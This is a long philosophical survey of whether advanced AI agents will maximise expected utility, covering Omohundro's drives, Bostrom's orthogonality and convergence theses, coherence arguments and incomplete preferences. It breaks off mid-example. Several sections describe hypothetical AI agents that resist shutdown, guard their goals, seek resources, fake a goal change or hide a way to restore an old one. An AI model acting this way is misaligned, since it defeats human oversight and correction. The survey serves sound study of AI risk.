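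In *A Biological Basis for Expected and Non-expected Utility* (1996), Robson argued that selection should have made people dislike a risk more when they share it with others than when each faces it separately, even if the odds for each person are the same. An ordinary utility function over a person's own results cannot express this preference. Robson and Robalino describe the debate that followed. In 2013 Robatto and Szentes showed that the difference between the two kinds of risk disappears in a model where births and deaths can happen at any moment and do not depend on age. In 2019 Robson and Samuelson found that the difference generally returns when fertility and mortality depend on age, though the separate risk is not always the better one. Laboratory experiments by Oprea and Robalino have since found that people treat the two kinds of risk differently, even when they share the risk only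 with the other people in the room. The evolutionary model predicted this difference, but the experiments don't show whether selection or learning is responsible for it.

### Organisms carry out adaptations

An animal need not be aiming at fitness, even where selection has strongly favoured one kind of behaviour. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, argued in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992) that we should think of individual organisms as carrying out adaptations, not as maximising fitness. An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped earlier generations to reproduce, and it goes on working in the same way when it no longer helps.

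In 1983 Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported that male jewel beetles in Western Australia were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles were brown and shiny and had small bumps near the base, rather like a female's wing cases. Before there were bottles in the bush, a male that approached large, shiny, bumpy brown objects would usually find a female. Someone might have predicted the attempts to mate with bottles from knowing which features attract the males, but not from assuming that beetles maximise fitness.

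Writers on artificial intelligence have borrowed this distinction to argue that a system need not aim at the reward used to train it. Sterelny suggests that behavioural ecology suits people in small foraging groups, and that economists' models became more suitable as societies grew larger and more complex. Tooby and Cosmides would expect the old adaptations to remain in both kinds of society. People still like sugar and fat, which were once hard to get and are now easy to buy. Many couples use contraception for years because they want sex but not a baby, and learning about Hamilton's rule would not usually change their minds.

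## The economic model is applied to advanced AI, from 1995

Engineers can choose what an artificial agent pursues, which nobody did for jewel beetles. They can begin by writing down a quantity and then look for a machine that gets as much of it as possible. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, wrote in *Human Compatible* (2019) that "a rational agent acts so as to maximise expected utility", and that AI has mainly been about working out how to build such machines. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, quote him as evidence that AI researchers take the economic standard for granted. Russell had explained more than twenty years earlier why no real machine can meet that standard.

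### The best program for a given machine

A perfectly rational agent at every instant takes the action with the highest expected utility, given what it has observed. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian pointed out that choosing an action takes computation, and computation takes time. Savage had run into this problem with the bet on a remote digit of π. A chess program could in principle follow every line of play to the end and return the best move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose because its time ran out.

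One remedy is to make the program choose how much to calculate before each move, as well as which move to play. But working out which calculations are worth doing is itself a calculation, and often a harder one. Herbert Simon, an economist who also helped found AI, had studied agents that satisfice, meaning they stop deliberating when they find an option that meets a preset standard. Russell and Subramanian thought that satisficing described many real decisions well, but that it gave designers no general guidance on what kind of agent to build.

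They proposed that designers should look for the best program instead of the best action. Let V(l, M, E) be the expected utility of running program l on machine M in a set of environments E. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program is

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), taken over every program l that M can run.

Perfect rationality requires the best of all conceivable ways of responding to observations, including ones that no machine could carry out in time. Bounded optimality requires only the best program that a given machine can run, so it can always be achieved. For example, a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of programs, and at least one of them must have the best average result in tournament chess. Russell and Subramanian admitted they could not yet say which one.

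They worked out the answer for a simpler machine, which reads the address on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. The machine jams if the next letter arrives before it has sorted the current one. Suppose it has three procedures for reading an address, and the slower ones give better results. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds. A procedure that needs 5 seconds has a 50 per cent chance of finishing in time, so if its answer is worth 0.5, running it has an expected value of 0.25. The table uses the qualities and times from one of their examples, and adds a machine that is twice as fast.

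| Procedure | Quality of its answer | Time needed | Expected value | Expected value on the faster machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 2 seconds | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.5 | 5 seconds | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| C | 0.7 | 7 seconds | 0.21 | 0.455 |

The machine could also run several procedures in turn and use the best answer it has when the next letter arrives. With these numbers, no sequence does better than running B alone on the slower machine or C alone on the faster one. The right program therefore depends on the hardware. A designer who insisted on the best answer to every letter would choose C for both machines, and the slower one would jam too often.

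A bounded-optimal agent may break the axioms of consistent choice. The shopper who compares only the first and last items in a catalogue could be running the best program for someone with his time and memory, even though his choices conflict. The agent also need not contain the utility function we use to judge it. Russell and Subramanian treated that function as part of the designer's problem, and nothing in the letter sorter represents the value of accuracy. So even if we knew that a program was the best possible one for some purpose, we could not infer that this purpose was its goal.

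### Omohundro's argument

Another computer scientist, Steve Omohundro, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems would come to have explicit utility functions whether or not their designers gave them any. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, described several "drives", by which he meant tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. He had given a shorter version of the argument the year before, and it has roughly these steps:

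1. The system has goals, and it takes the actions that it expects to achieve them best.
2. One thing it can do is change its own software or hardware. An improvement helps it in everything it does afterwards, so it will try to improve itself.
3. If it does not act as an expected-utility maximiser, it can lose resources and get nothing in return.
4. It will therefore remove such weaknesses as it improves itself, until it behaves like the rational agent of economic theory and represents its preferences as a utility function.
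5. It will protect that function, because a future version of itself with a different function would pursue something else.
6. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, and hard to achieve after being switched off. It will therefore seek resources and try to survive.

Omohundro's argument applies to any system that pursues goals, whether it consists of neural networks, logical rules or programs evolved by trial and error. He also doubted that engineers could prevent such a system from improving itself. If they locked it out of its own code, it would try to get around the restriction, and if they gave it an aversion to changing itself, it might build another agent to do the work.

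Omohundro's *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* illustrates a wasteful preference with a driver who would rather be in San Francisco than Palo Alto, in Berkeley than San Francisco, and in Palo Alto than Berkeley. The driver keeps circling between the three cities, using up time and petrol. In the money pump, a head of department exploits the agent's preferences, but the driver loses out even if nobody knows about the preferences or tries to exploit them. Omohundro also used cases with uncertain outcomes, in which an agent accepts a bookmaker's bets one by one and loses money overall whatever happens.

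Omohundro relied on the theorems of von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage, but used them for a different purpose. He saw that there was no reason to think an AI system produced by a complicated process would obey the axioms. He thought it more persuasive to show that a system that broke them would be worse off, and so would have its own reason to change.

But removing an inconsistency does not determine which goal the system will adopt. The driver can break the cycle by dropping any one of the three preferences, so we can predict that the driving will stop but not where. Without the preference for Palo Alto over Berkeley, the driver will settle in Berkeley. Without the preference for Berkeley over San Francisco, the driver will settle in San Francisco, and without the preference for San Francisco over Palo Alto, in Palo Alto. Omohundro drew on a similar point to warn that if engineers do not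 choose a utility function for an advanced system at the start, the system will end up choosing one for itself.

### Why evolution leaves more mistakes

Omohundro admitted that the rational agent of economics is a poor description of people, which he explained by evolution. His example was a male bird that mistook its reflection in the shiny bumper of his family's car for a rival and flew at it for hours every day for a month. Its species had not evolved among shiny bumpers, so selection had never favored males that ignored them. Selection removes only mistakes that currently reduce the number of offspring an animal leaves, and competitors in a market likewise exploit only mistakes that somebody has found.

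A system that can inspect its own design can look for situations that would cause it trouble, including ones that have never happened, and change itself in advance. Omohundro therefore expected economic theory to describe advanced AI better than it describes humans.

Omohundro did attach a condition: removing a weakness must not take too many resources. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), published under the name of his company, Self-Aware Systems, includes this condition in its prediction. A powerful system should come close to the best behaviour possible with its resources, and should become more rational as it acquires more. This brings his claim closer to bounded optimality, but it also weakens the conclusion. If checking all its preferences for circles would use more resources than the circles would ever waste, the system should leave some circles in place.

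### Protecting the goal and staying switched on

In a 2008 conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro imagined an agent that loves books. If an arsonist changed its goal to burning them, the agent would do more harm to what it now cares about than if it stopped working. An agent that foresees this will keep copies of its utility function in safe places. In an earlier talk, he had compared the agent to someone deciding whether to try crack cocaine. They might be blissfully happy as an addict, but they judge that life by the values they have now.

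Omohundro allowed three exceptions. A utility function could refer to itself, as when an agent wants the function stored inside it to have the value zero for as long as possible. An agent short of memory might delete parts of its function that it never expects to use. An agent might also add a desire for revenge and let others see it, to deter attacks.

He also considered whether a system would cheat by interfering with its own measure of success, as rats with wires in their pleasure centres pressed a lever and ignored food. A chess robot might count its wins in a register. If its utility is the number in the register, the easiest way to raise it is to change that number, but doing so achieves nothing if its utility is the number of games it actually wins.

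He also used the same chess robot as an example of a system that resists being switched off. Its utility is the number of games it will win, and it can't win any once unplugged, so it resists even though its program says nothing about survival. It will also seek more matter and energy, and in the long run most of these are in space. "You're building a chess machine, and the damn thing wants to build a spaceship," he told his audience. He thought designers could counteract these tendencies by choosing the utility function carefully. He also thought that even an agent with no moral sense would behave if society reliably punished bad behaviour by more than the agent could gain from it.

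### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, restated the argument as two claims. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. An artificial agent might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, calculating the digits of π or making paperclips. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom listed preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. He avoided the word "drive" because people don't feel a drive to fill in their tax returns, even though doing so helps them get most of the things they want.

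He used "intelligence" to mean something like "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Both theses depend on this definition. If intelligence is skill at finding means, more of it does not give an agent different ends, so intelligence and ends can vary independently. The more of this skill an agent has, the more likely it is to notice that resources and survival would help it achieve its ends.

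Bostrom illustrated the definition with Parfit's man who does not mind pain on future Tuesdays. Bostrom said that Parfit may be right to call the man irrational, but that the man could still be excellent at planning and prediction. The orthogonality thesis is about intelligence in this sense, so it can hold even if some goals are contrary to reason. It does not require Hume's theory of motivation either. Even if some beliefs can motivate an agent on their own, the agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might be very intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs.

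With this definition, the orthogonality thesis implies very little about which agents will exist. Bostrom said in a note that it concerns what is logically possible, and that giving a superintelligent agent a particular goal might still be very hard in practice. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses writers on AI risk of defending the modest claim that intelligent agents could have harmful goals and then relying on a much stronger one about how likely such goals are. That is a fair objection to anyone who does this. We can't tell which goals are likely without knowing how people will build the agents.

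### How far do the means converge?

Bostrom was more cautious than Omohundro about some of the means agents would use to reach their goals. An agent whose inconsistent beliefs would let a clever bookmaker take its money has little reason to fix them all if it never expects to meet such a bookmaker, or if it refuses all bets. An agent with good advisers may not need much intelligence of its own. The need for intelligence can also fall over time, as it does for the sea squirt larva, which digests part of its brain after fixing itself permanently to a rock.

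Bostrom was less cautious about resources. He argued that a modest goal does not guarantee modest behaviour if the agent maximises expected utility and has nothing else to do. Suppose an agent wants only to have made exactly 32 paperclips, and is 99 per cent sure that it has. Checking them and correcting any mistake can raise its expected utility by up to 1 per cent of the difference in utility between success and failure. Another check will add less, but unless checking has a drawback that matters to the agent, it will go on checking and look for better equipment to check with. Bostrom accepted that resources may not be worth acquiring for an agent with poor technology, or for one whose rivals have already taken everything within reach.

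In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asked how much of the list follows from decision theory alone. He found three choices that an agent with randomly chosen desires is more likely than not to favour.

Such an agent leans towards options that leave less to chance. Suppose two of its three options each lead to a certain outcome, the third is a coin toss between two other outcomes, and we pick each outcome's utility at random between 0 and 1. The coin toss averages two utilities, so its expected utility is less often very high, and it is the best option about 29 per cent of the time, compared with about 35 per cent for each of the others. The agent also leans towards options that give it more choices later. If one option leads to a single outcome and another to a choice of two, the second option includes the best of the three outcomes two times in three. Finally,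 the agent leans towards keeping its present desires. When it later has to choose between two outcomes, it is certain to pick the one it now prefers if its desires have stayed the same, but has only an even chance if someone has replaced them at random.

Gallow found no such bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concluded that the three biases he did find give at best weak support to the prediction that superintelligent machines will probably cause a catastrophe. Being switched off usually ends an agent's choices, so the preference for more choices will often favour survival. But an agent with random desires might care mostly about what happens after it is switched off. Also, nobody will build agents with random desires, and the desires people give them could strengthen or weaken the biases.

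Christian Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), was more favourable to convergence, finding some truth in the claim that power is useful for most final goals. But he thought the claim might not help much in predicting what an agent will do, because we often cannot say which of two options gives more power until we know what the agent wants. For example, an agent choosing between a fleet of ships and a laboratory gets more power from the ships if it wants to move grain, and from the laboratory if it wants to cure a disease. Tarsney thought the claim more informative about an agent with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, since an agent that can have both the fleet and the laboratory does not need to compare them.

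### Would a general intelligence keep such a goal?

Bostrom's definition of intelligence leaves out the ability to judge goals, and Müller and Cannon argued that people who warn of danger from AI cannot consistently do the same. They stated the case for danger as an argument with two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI could end humanity.

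Müller and Cannon thought both premises true, but in different senses of "intelligence". In the premise about control, superintelligence means doing far better than people in nearly every kind of thinking we care about, including thinking about what is worth doing. The orthogonality thesis is true only if intelligence means skill at finding ways to achieve goals. If the word has different meanings in the two premises, the conclusion does not follow.

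Suppose "intelligence" means general intelligence in both cases. People sometimes reflect on their goals, change them, and act on the change. Someone brought up to count grains of sand, for example, could come to wonder why they do it. We would need a new argument to show that a much more intelligent agent would not also reflect on its goals, change them, and act on the change.

Suppose instead that intelligence is taken throughout the argument to be skill at finding means. Programs already play chess and Go better than any person, and they endanger nobody because they take nothing beyond the board into account. Omohundro's chess robot is dangerous because it also takes its electricity supply into account. Müller and Cannon described this as moving to a wider frame, where a frame is whatever an agent treats as relevant to its problem. People do this easily. An adult playing chess with a small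 child may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. A soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, while a general also has to decide which battles are worth winning.

They then imagined a Go program that maximises expected utility and is intelligent enough to be dangerous. Its supposed thoughts include robbing a bank to bribe its opponent and killing everyone to improve its chances of winning, but not that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon saw no reason why the program could have the first two thoughts but not the third. They asked why a program that can work out that the power switch is relevant would never work out that reflecting on its goal is relevant.

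In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) accepted that a superintelligent agent could reflect on its final goal, and sometimes would. But he argued that it would need a criterion to decide whether another goal was better. An agent that now wants only paperclips would ask whether it would produce more of them by keeping this goal or by switching to another, such as preserving ecosystems. The answer would nearly always be to keep it. On this view, the agent still judges alternatives by its current goal, however wide the frame in which it considers them.

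Häggström also denied that the thoughts missing from the Go program's list show a lack of intelligence. The program can consider whether killing everyone has negative utility, but it will reject the claim because, to this program, negative utility means winning fewer games. A more intelligent agent should accept fewer false claims, and it will also reject the claim that the moon is made of cheese.

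A moral realist, who holds that some moral claims are true whatever anyone wants, will reply that this changes the subject, because saying that killing everyone is bad is not a prediction about games of Go. Häggström recognised this and suggested replacing the claim with one that does not depend on the program's goal, such as that killing everyone would reduce the world's total pleasure minus suffering. A superintelligent program would see that this new claim is true, but would not necessarily care about it.

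### Understanding a reason and acting on it

Häggström argued that reflection would change the program's goal only if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and any such agent that knew them would be moved to act on them. He called this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. Philosophers dispute every part of it. Many moral realists, for example, think that a person can know what is right and feel no inclination to do it.

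Müller and Cannon had anticipated the reply that insight might come without motivation. They pointed out that in several ethical traditions, including Kant's but not Hume's, really knowing that an act is right provides some motivation to do it. They said that defenders of the case for danger who side with Hume need to argue for his view, and should also ask whether a superintelligent agent could exist without any motivation.

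Bostrom had a reply that does not depend on Hume. Even if there are moral facts that move anyone who fully understands them, full understanding might require some faculty besides skill at planning and prediction, and an agent could lack that faculty and still be very capable. Such an agent would not be fully rational, and perhaps not generally intelligent, but it would be no less dangerous. This seems to me the best reply to Müller and Cannon, because their objection depends on what "superintelligent" means. An agent that can outwit every government and scientist would still be dangerous if it fell short of the definition in one respect. Müller and Cannon could answer that nobody can understand people well enough to outwit them without understanding what they have reason to do, but a skilled confidence trickster knows what his victims care about and still robs them.

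Häggström also acknowledged a weakness in his own position. A biologist, Patrik Lindenfors, had asked him why such an intelligent agent could not see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips and change its mind. Häggström had answered that an agent that did this never really had paperclips as its final goal, but something like "paperclips, until I find a worthier goal". But this answer assumes that an agent can have a final goal that reflection would not change, which is what Lindenfors was asking about.

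The answer also makes the prediction hard to test. If an agent keeps its goal, the theory is right, and if it gives the goal up, we say that it had a different goal all along. To test the prediction, we would have to say beforehand which goal we think the agent has, as with the diner.

Müller and Cannon's evidence that reflection can change goals comes from people, and Häggström thought people were a poor guide. We do not know exactly what our final goals are, if we have any, so we try out different ones and let other people influence us. The paperclip maximiser in his example knows exactly what it wants, which is a good reason to doubt that it would reason itself into caring about ecosystems. But this means his reply applies only to agents that resemble the paperclip maximiser. An agent with several vague and conflicting aims would have something to reflect about, and might end up with a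 goal that none of its designers intended.

Even if reflection led every intelligent agent to the moral truth, we might not survive. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom had considered the possibility that only the total amount of pleasure matters. A superintelligent agent would then have a strong reason to turn all available matter, including us, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. He suggested, however, leaving one galaxy for people. Müller and Cannon themselves thought there were some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they did not advocate it.

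Stuart Armstrong, another writer on AI risk, suggested to Häggström that there may be positions between the orthogonality thesis and the Tall Order. The orthogonality thesis implies that an agent reflecting on its goal could end up with almost any goal, while the Tall Order implies that it would always end up with the same one. Reflection might instead lead agents to one of a moderate number of goals. Designers would then need to find out which starting goals lead to a good one.

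### Changing a goal in order to achieve it

An agent that doesn't care about moral truth may still have reason to give up its goal. Bostrom and Omohundro had treated such cases as exceptions, but Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argued in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that they could be common. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that at least matches human abilities across all domains.) They gave three conditions that account for most such cases: the agent expects to do better by its old utility function if it adopts a new one, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

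Their simplest example is a promise. An AGI wants Alice to help it, and offers her a reward if she does. Suppose the AGI's utility is the number of paperclips it ends up with. If Alice refuses to help, it will have 50. If she helps, it will have 90 if it pays her and 100 if it doesn't. Once she has helped, it does better by keeping the reward. Alice can see this in advance, so she refuses, and the AGI is left with 50.

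Now suppose the AGI visibly changes its utility function so that breaking a promise counts as a loss of 20 paperclips. After Alice has helped, paying her is worth 90 and cheating her is worth 80, so it will pay. Alice can see this, so she helps. The AGI ends up with 90 paperclips instead of 50, which is better by its original utility function. Similarly, an agent that would gain nothing by carrying out a threat can make others believe the threat by coming to value revenge.

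Häggström described a more drastic case, in which a more powerful agent captures a paperclip maximiser and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. If it refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. If it agrees, the captor will build a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips and look after it for ever. The maximiser rewrites its goal because doing so will lead to more paperclips. It has found nothing wrong with wanting paperclips and sees no other reason to care about ecosystems.

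By the economic standard, the agent was rational before the change, in making it, and afterwards. A classical standard that includes reasons for ends would require a separate judgment of the new goal, since an agent can acquire a worthy or a terrible goal this way. Bostrom mentions that couples sometimes do something similar when they decide to have a child, knowing that they will come to love it for its own sake, although they may not yet care much for children.

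How often an agent would do this depends on its surroundings. Miller and colleagues distinguished three situations. An AGI much more powerful than everyone else has no need to please or frighten anybody, so it will keep its original goal. An AGI with a few powerful neighbours will probably make some changes. Among many equally powerful AGIs, where falling slightly behind means destruction, each will keep giving up a little more of its original goal for a small advantage, until nearly all of them want the same things. In the paper's opening story, an AGI that once wanted only paperclips ends up with a utility function that gives paperclips a small percentage of the weight.

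They regarded this as a counterexample to a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, on which more or less any goal can be combined with any level of intelligence in every environment. It does not refute a weaker version, on which each combination is possible in some environment. Bostrom's claim about what is possible in principle requires only the weaker version, but predicting a particular agent's goals also requires knowing what other agents are nearby and what those agents can see.

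The argument is weakest where it relies on others being able to observe the change. An AGI that could profit from changing its utility function could also profit from only appearing to change it. Its ability to change might make others trust it less, because it could change again once Alice had helped. Miller and colleagues imagine an AGI that rewrites its code to make its goals easier for people to understand. By the time it is powerful enough to do as it likes with humanity, it no longer wants to turn people into paperclips. But its earlier self may have hidden a mechanism to restore the old goal, so it spends a good deal of its computing power searching for one.

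## Must capable agents maximise expected utility? The dispute since 2018

The machine that searches its own code for its old goal has a utility function because the people who imagined it gave it one. To predict that real machines will have one too, writers on AI risk usually adapt Omohundro's argument that a system which breaks the economic axioms will lose resources. They call the result the coherence argument, and it has four steps:

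1. An agent that cannot be described as maximising expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy. One strategy dominates another if it is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.
2. A sufficiently advanced agent will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So we can describe a sufficiently advanced agent as maximising expected utility.
4. An agent of this kind will probably seek resources, protect its goal and resist shutdown.

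Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2. Since 2018, critics have attacked each of the others.

### A utility function for any behaviour

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, objected to the move from step 3 to step 4. An agent's policy is a rule that fixes what it will do after any history, where a history is everything it has observed and done so far. Take any policy, and give a utility of 1 to every complete history in which the agent follows it and 0 to every other history. The agent then gets the highest possible utility by doing what it was going to do anyway. (Shah awarded a point at each step instead. Scoring whole histories also works when one of the agent's actions can end its run early.)

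Suppose a robot twitches three times, left or right each time, so there are eight possible sequences. If its policy is left, right, left, we can assign that sequence a utility of 1 and the other seven a utility of 0, which makes the robot an expected-utility maximiser. If its policy were right, right, right, we would write a different utility function. Either way, we have to know what the robot will do before we can write the function, so the function predicts nothing new.

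The same method explains away money pumps. Omohundro's driver, who keeps circling between three cities, wastes petrol only if the driver wants something other than circling. If the history with the highest utility is one of circling until the tank is empty, the driver loses nothing by doing so.

Nobody would expect the twitching robot to gather resources or defend its power switch. One could object that the coherence argument was only about intelligent agents. Shah replied that a twitching robot could contain an excellent model of the world that had no influence on its movements. He agreed that nobody would build such a robot, but that is a fact about what people want from machines, and the argument was supposed to work without such facts.

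Shah made a similar point about the warning that a slightly wrong utility function could be catastrophic. If we score histories one by one and mistakenly give a 1 to a history in which someone stubs their toe, the result is only a stubbed toe. The warning applies to functions that are wrong about some broad matter, such as whether people care that their experiences are real, and these are a small and unusual part of all possible utility functions.

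To make predictions, then, we have to restrict what the agent's goals can be about. One restriction is to let utility depend only on the state of the world at a given time. If the driver cares only about which city the car is in and how much petrol is left, driving in circles is a mistake, and we can predict that a capable driver will stop. But this restriction rules out too much, including the goal of winning at chess without cheating. A player with that goal cares how the pieces reached their final position, and the same position can be reached with or without cheating. Shah saw no reason to assume that an AI system would care only about states.

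Several replies accepted Shah's logic but denied that it settled much. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) called his argument technically sound but argued that it missed an important connection between obeying the axioms and pursuing goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defended a weaker claim than the one Shah had attacked, namely that coherence might push agents towards goals without guaranteeing that they have any. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* takes a similar view, accepting that coherence is consistent with any behaviour but predicting some pressure towards coherence.

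The pressure is easiest to see in an agent that already cares about outcomes. A driver who wants to be in a good city and dislikes wasting petrol has a reason to change after noticing the circle. The twitching robot has no such reason, because it does not want anything that twitching prevents. The coherence argument therefore also has to assume that the agent cares mainly about outcomes, which the axioms do not imply.

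### Measuring whether an agent has a goal

Anyone who tries to measure goal-directedness has to choose a restriction on goals and state it. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compared two ways of producing a policy. We can pick one at random from all the policies available. Or we can pick a reward function at random, which is like a utility function that gives out its points step by step, and then find a policy that does nearly as well as possible by it. Their measure of goal-directedness is

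G = P(policy | chosen to suit a random reward function) / P(policy | chosen at random).

If G is well above 1, the policy looks more like the work of something pursuing a goal than like an accident.

A robot is in a building with two rooms. At each step it can stay where it is or change rooms, so it has four simple policies. We first give each room a random reward between 0 and 1, which the robot collects at every step it spends there. Its best policy is to go to the better room and stay. Next we reward moves instead, with separate random rewards for staying on the left, staying on the right, crossing to the left and crossing to the right. The table shows how often each policy is best for a robot that cares about the long run.

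| Policy | Chance of picking it at random | Chance that it is best, rewards for rooms | G | Chance that it is best, rewards for moves | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the left room and stay | 25% | 50% | 2 | 35% | 1.4 |
| Go to the right room and stay | 25% | 50% | 2 | 35% | 1.4 |
| Always change rooms | 25% | 0% | 0 | 29% | 1.2 |
| Never change rooms | 25% | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |

A robot that paces back and forth for ever seems aimless if goals can only be about rooms, but mildly purposeful if they can be about moves. If we instead give a random reward to each complete history, every sequence of moves is equally likely to be the best, so G is 1 for all of them, which is Shah's result again.

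Xu and Rivera tried their measure on 10,000 randomly generated environments, each with ten states and four actions. They found good policies for half of the environments, assigned random policies to the rest, and trained a simple classifier to distinguish the two kinds. The most useful feature was whether a policy made the agent stay put, followed by how many other states it could reach. Policies rated as more goal-directed kept more of the environment within reach, which fits the idea that agents with goals tend to keep their options open.

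They also trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter language model, scoring some on every word or word fragment in a text and others on only one or ten. A classifier that used the models' internal activity could partly distinguish these copies, even on a different set of mathematics problems. This is evidence about how a model was trained, but it falls far short of showing that the model has a goal.

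We can also look for an agent's goal by changing its surroundings. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, imagines connecting a thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat runs the air conditioner, and the room gets colder. A person who wanted a warm room would notice and turn the machine off. Levine describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that keep doing well when someone alters their environment in many such ways. For almost all decision problems of a certain kind, we can infer from such an agent's choices how it must model the relevant parts of the world.

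But the theorem assumes that we already know the agent's utility function. Without that assumption, the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and beliefs. Suppose a delivery drone puts a pizza down in the middle of a motorway. It may want to deliver the pizza and have a bad map, or it may have a good map and want to stop the traffic. We cannot tell which by watching it fly unless we assume something about what drones are likely to want or believe. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that even favouring simpler explanations does not rule out the hypothesis that people consistently choose what they least prefer.

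### The egg and the wedding album

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, examined the theorems that writers on AI risk cite for step 1 of the coherence argument and found that none establishes it. Neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem nor Savage's is about losses. Step 1 seems the safest part of the argument because these writers usually present it as a matter of mathematics.

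Dutch book arguments do involve losses, since a Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees an overall loss. Someone who thinks rain and no rain each have a 60 per cent chance will pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and another 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't, so she spends £1.20 to win £1. But these arguments restrict only an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest to step 1, since it links dominated policies with expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

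Thornley thought the argument fails at completeness, the axiom that an agent faced with any two lotteries either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent that always chooses something when it has to can still violate this axiom, because there are two ways of having no preference. Suppose a woman does not care which of two pots of ten dollars she gets. If adding a dollar to the first pot makes her prefer it, she was indifferent. But suppose she also has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and still has none when we add a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent with even one such gap violates completeness.

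A money pump for such an agent, which Thornley takes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, needs three options. Let A be the egg with a dollar, A− the egg alone, and B the album. The woman prefers A to A−, but she does not rank B against either of them. She starts with A and knows that she will get two offers:

1. She can exchange A for B. She has no preference between them, so she may accept.
2. If she has accepted, she can exchange B for A−. She has no preference here either, so she may accept again.

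If she accepts both, she has the egg without the dollar, when she could have kept the egg and the dollar by doing nothing.

In the money pump for cyclical preferences, Mr S. wanted each exchange enough to pay for it, but the woman has no preference for making either exchange. She can avoid the loss by never choosing an option that she likes less than one she has already turned down. Having given up A, she will not take A−, so she keeps the album. She does not have to act against any preference, because she never preferred A− to the album.

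Thornley proved that the rule works for any agent that knows which offers are coming, can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones, and has transitive preferences. Suppose such an agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. Because it looked ahead, it would have turned down X only if at least one of Y and Z was no worse than X. The rule could make it act against a preference only by forbidding Y and leaving it with Z when it prefers Y. But the rule forbids Y only if Y is worse than X. Since preferences are transitive, Z would then be worse than X too, and the agent would have chosen X. An agent that does not know the later offers may still lose, but the loss would be due to its ignorance, and an agent with complete preferences can lose that way too.

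### Would the gaps last?

The rule makes the woman's choices depend on her past. Suppose her sister also has the album and receives the same offer of the egg, but has never owned the egg and the dollar. The sister may accept, while the woman must refuse. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends expected utility theory as a requirement of rationality. One of his principles, decision-tree separability, holds that what an agent may rationally choose depends only on what it can still reach. So if the sister may take the egg, the woman may too. Each exchange is then rationally permitted, though together they lead to a sure loss, and Gustafsson blames the gap in her preferences.

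This dispute matters because Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, continuity and independence all assume completeness. His principle is attractive, since we often tell people to think about the options they still have instead of the ones they have given up. But step 2 is a prediction about what artificial agents will do. A designer could build an agent that remembers which options it has turned down, and it would keep its dollar even if philosophers called it irrational. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that Petersen (2023) worked out a formal rule that protects any agent with incomplete preferences from money pumps, and they take this as a reason to doubt the separability principle itself. They add that many decision theorists require only that the gaps in an agent's preferences can be filled without contradiction. The woman meets this requirement, since she could rank the album above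 both versions of the egg, below both, or in between.

She swaps the egg and the dollar for the album and then keeps it, as though the album were her favourite. One could therefore argue that an agent following Thornley's rule looks like a maximiser from the outside, and that step 3 requires nothing more. This argument fits what she actually did. But if she had refused the first exchange, she would have looked as though she preferred the egg and the dollar, and we can't predict from her preferences whether she will accept or refuse.

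John Wentworth and David Lorell gave a different reason to expect complete preferences in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They argued that an agent with gaps can usually do better by committing itself to fill them. Imagine a hospital's scheduling agent that cares about patients' waiting time and nurses' rest, and has no exchange rate between them. It refuses any change that makes either one worse. Each day, one of two opportunities turns up, with equal probability:

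- Swap 1 cuts waiting by three hours and costs the nurses one hour of rest.
- Swap 2 gives the nurses three more hours of rest and adds one hour of waiting.

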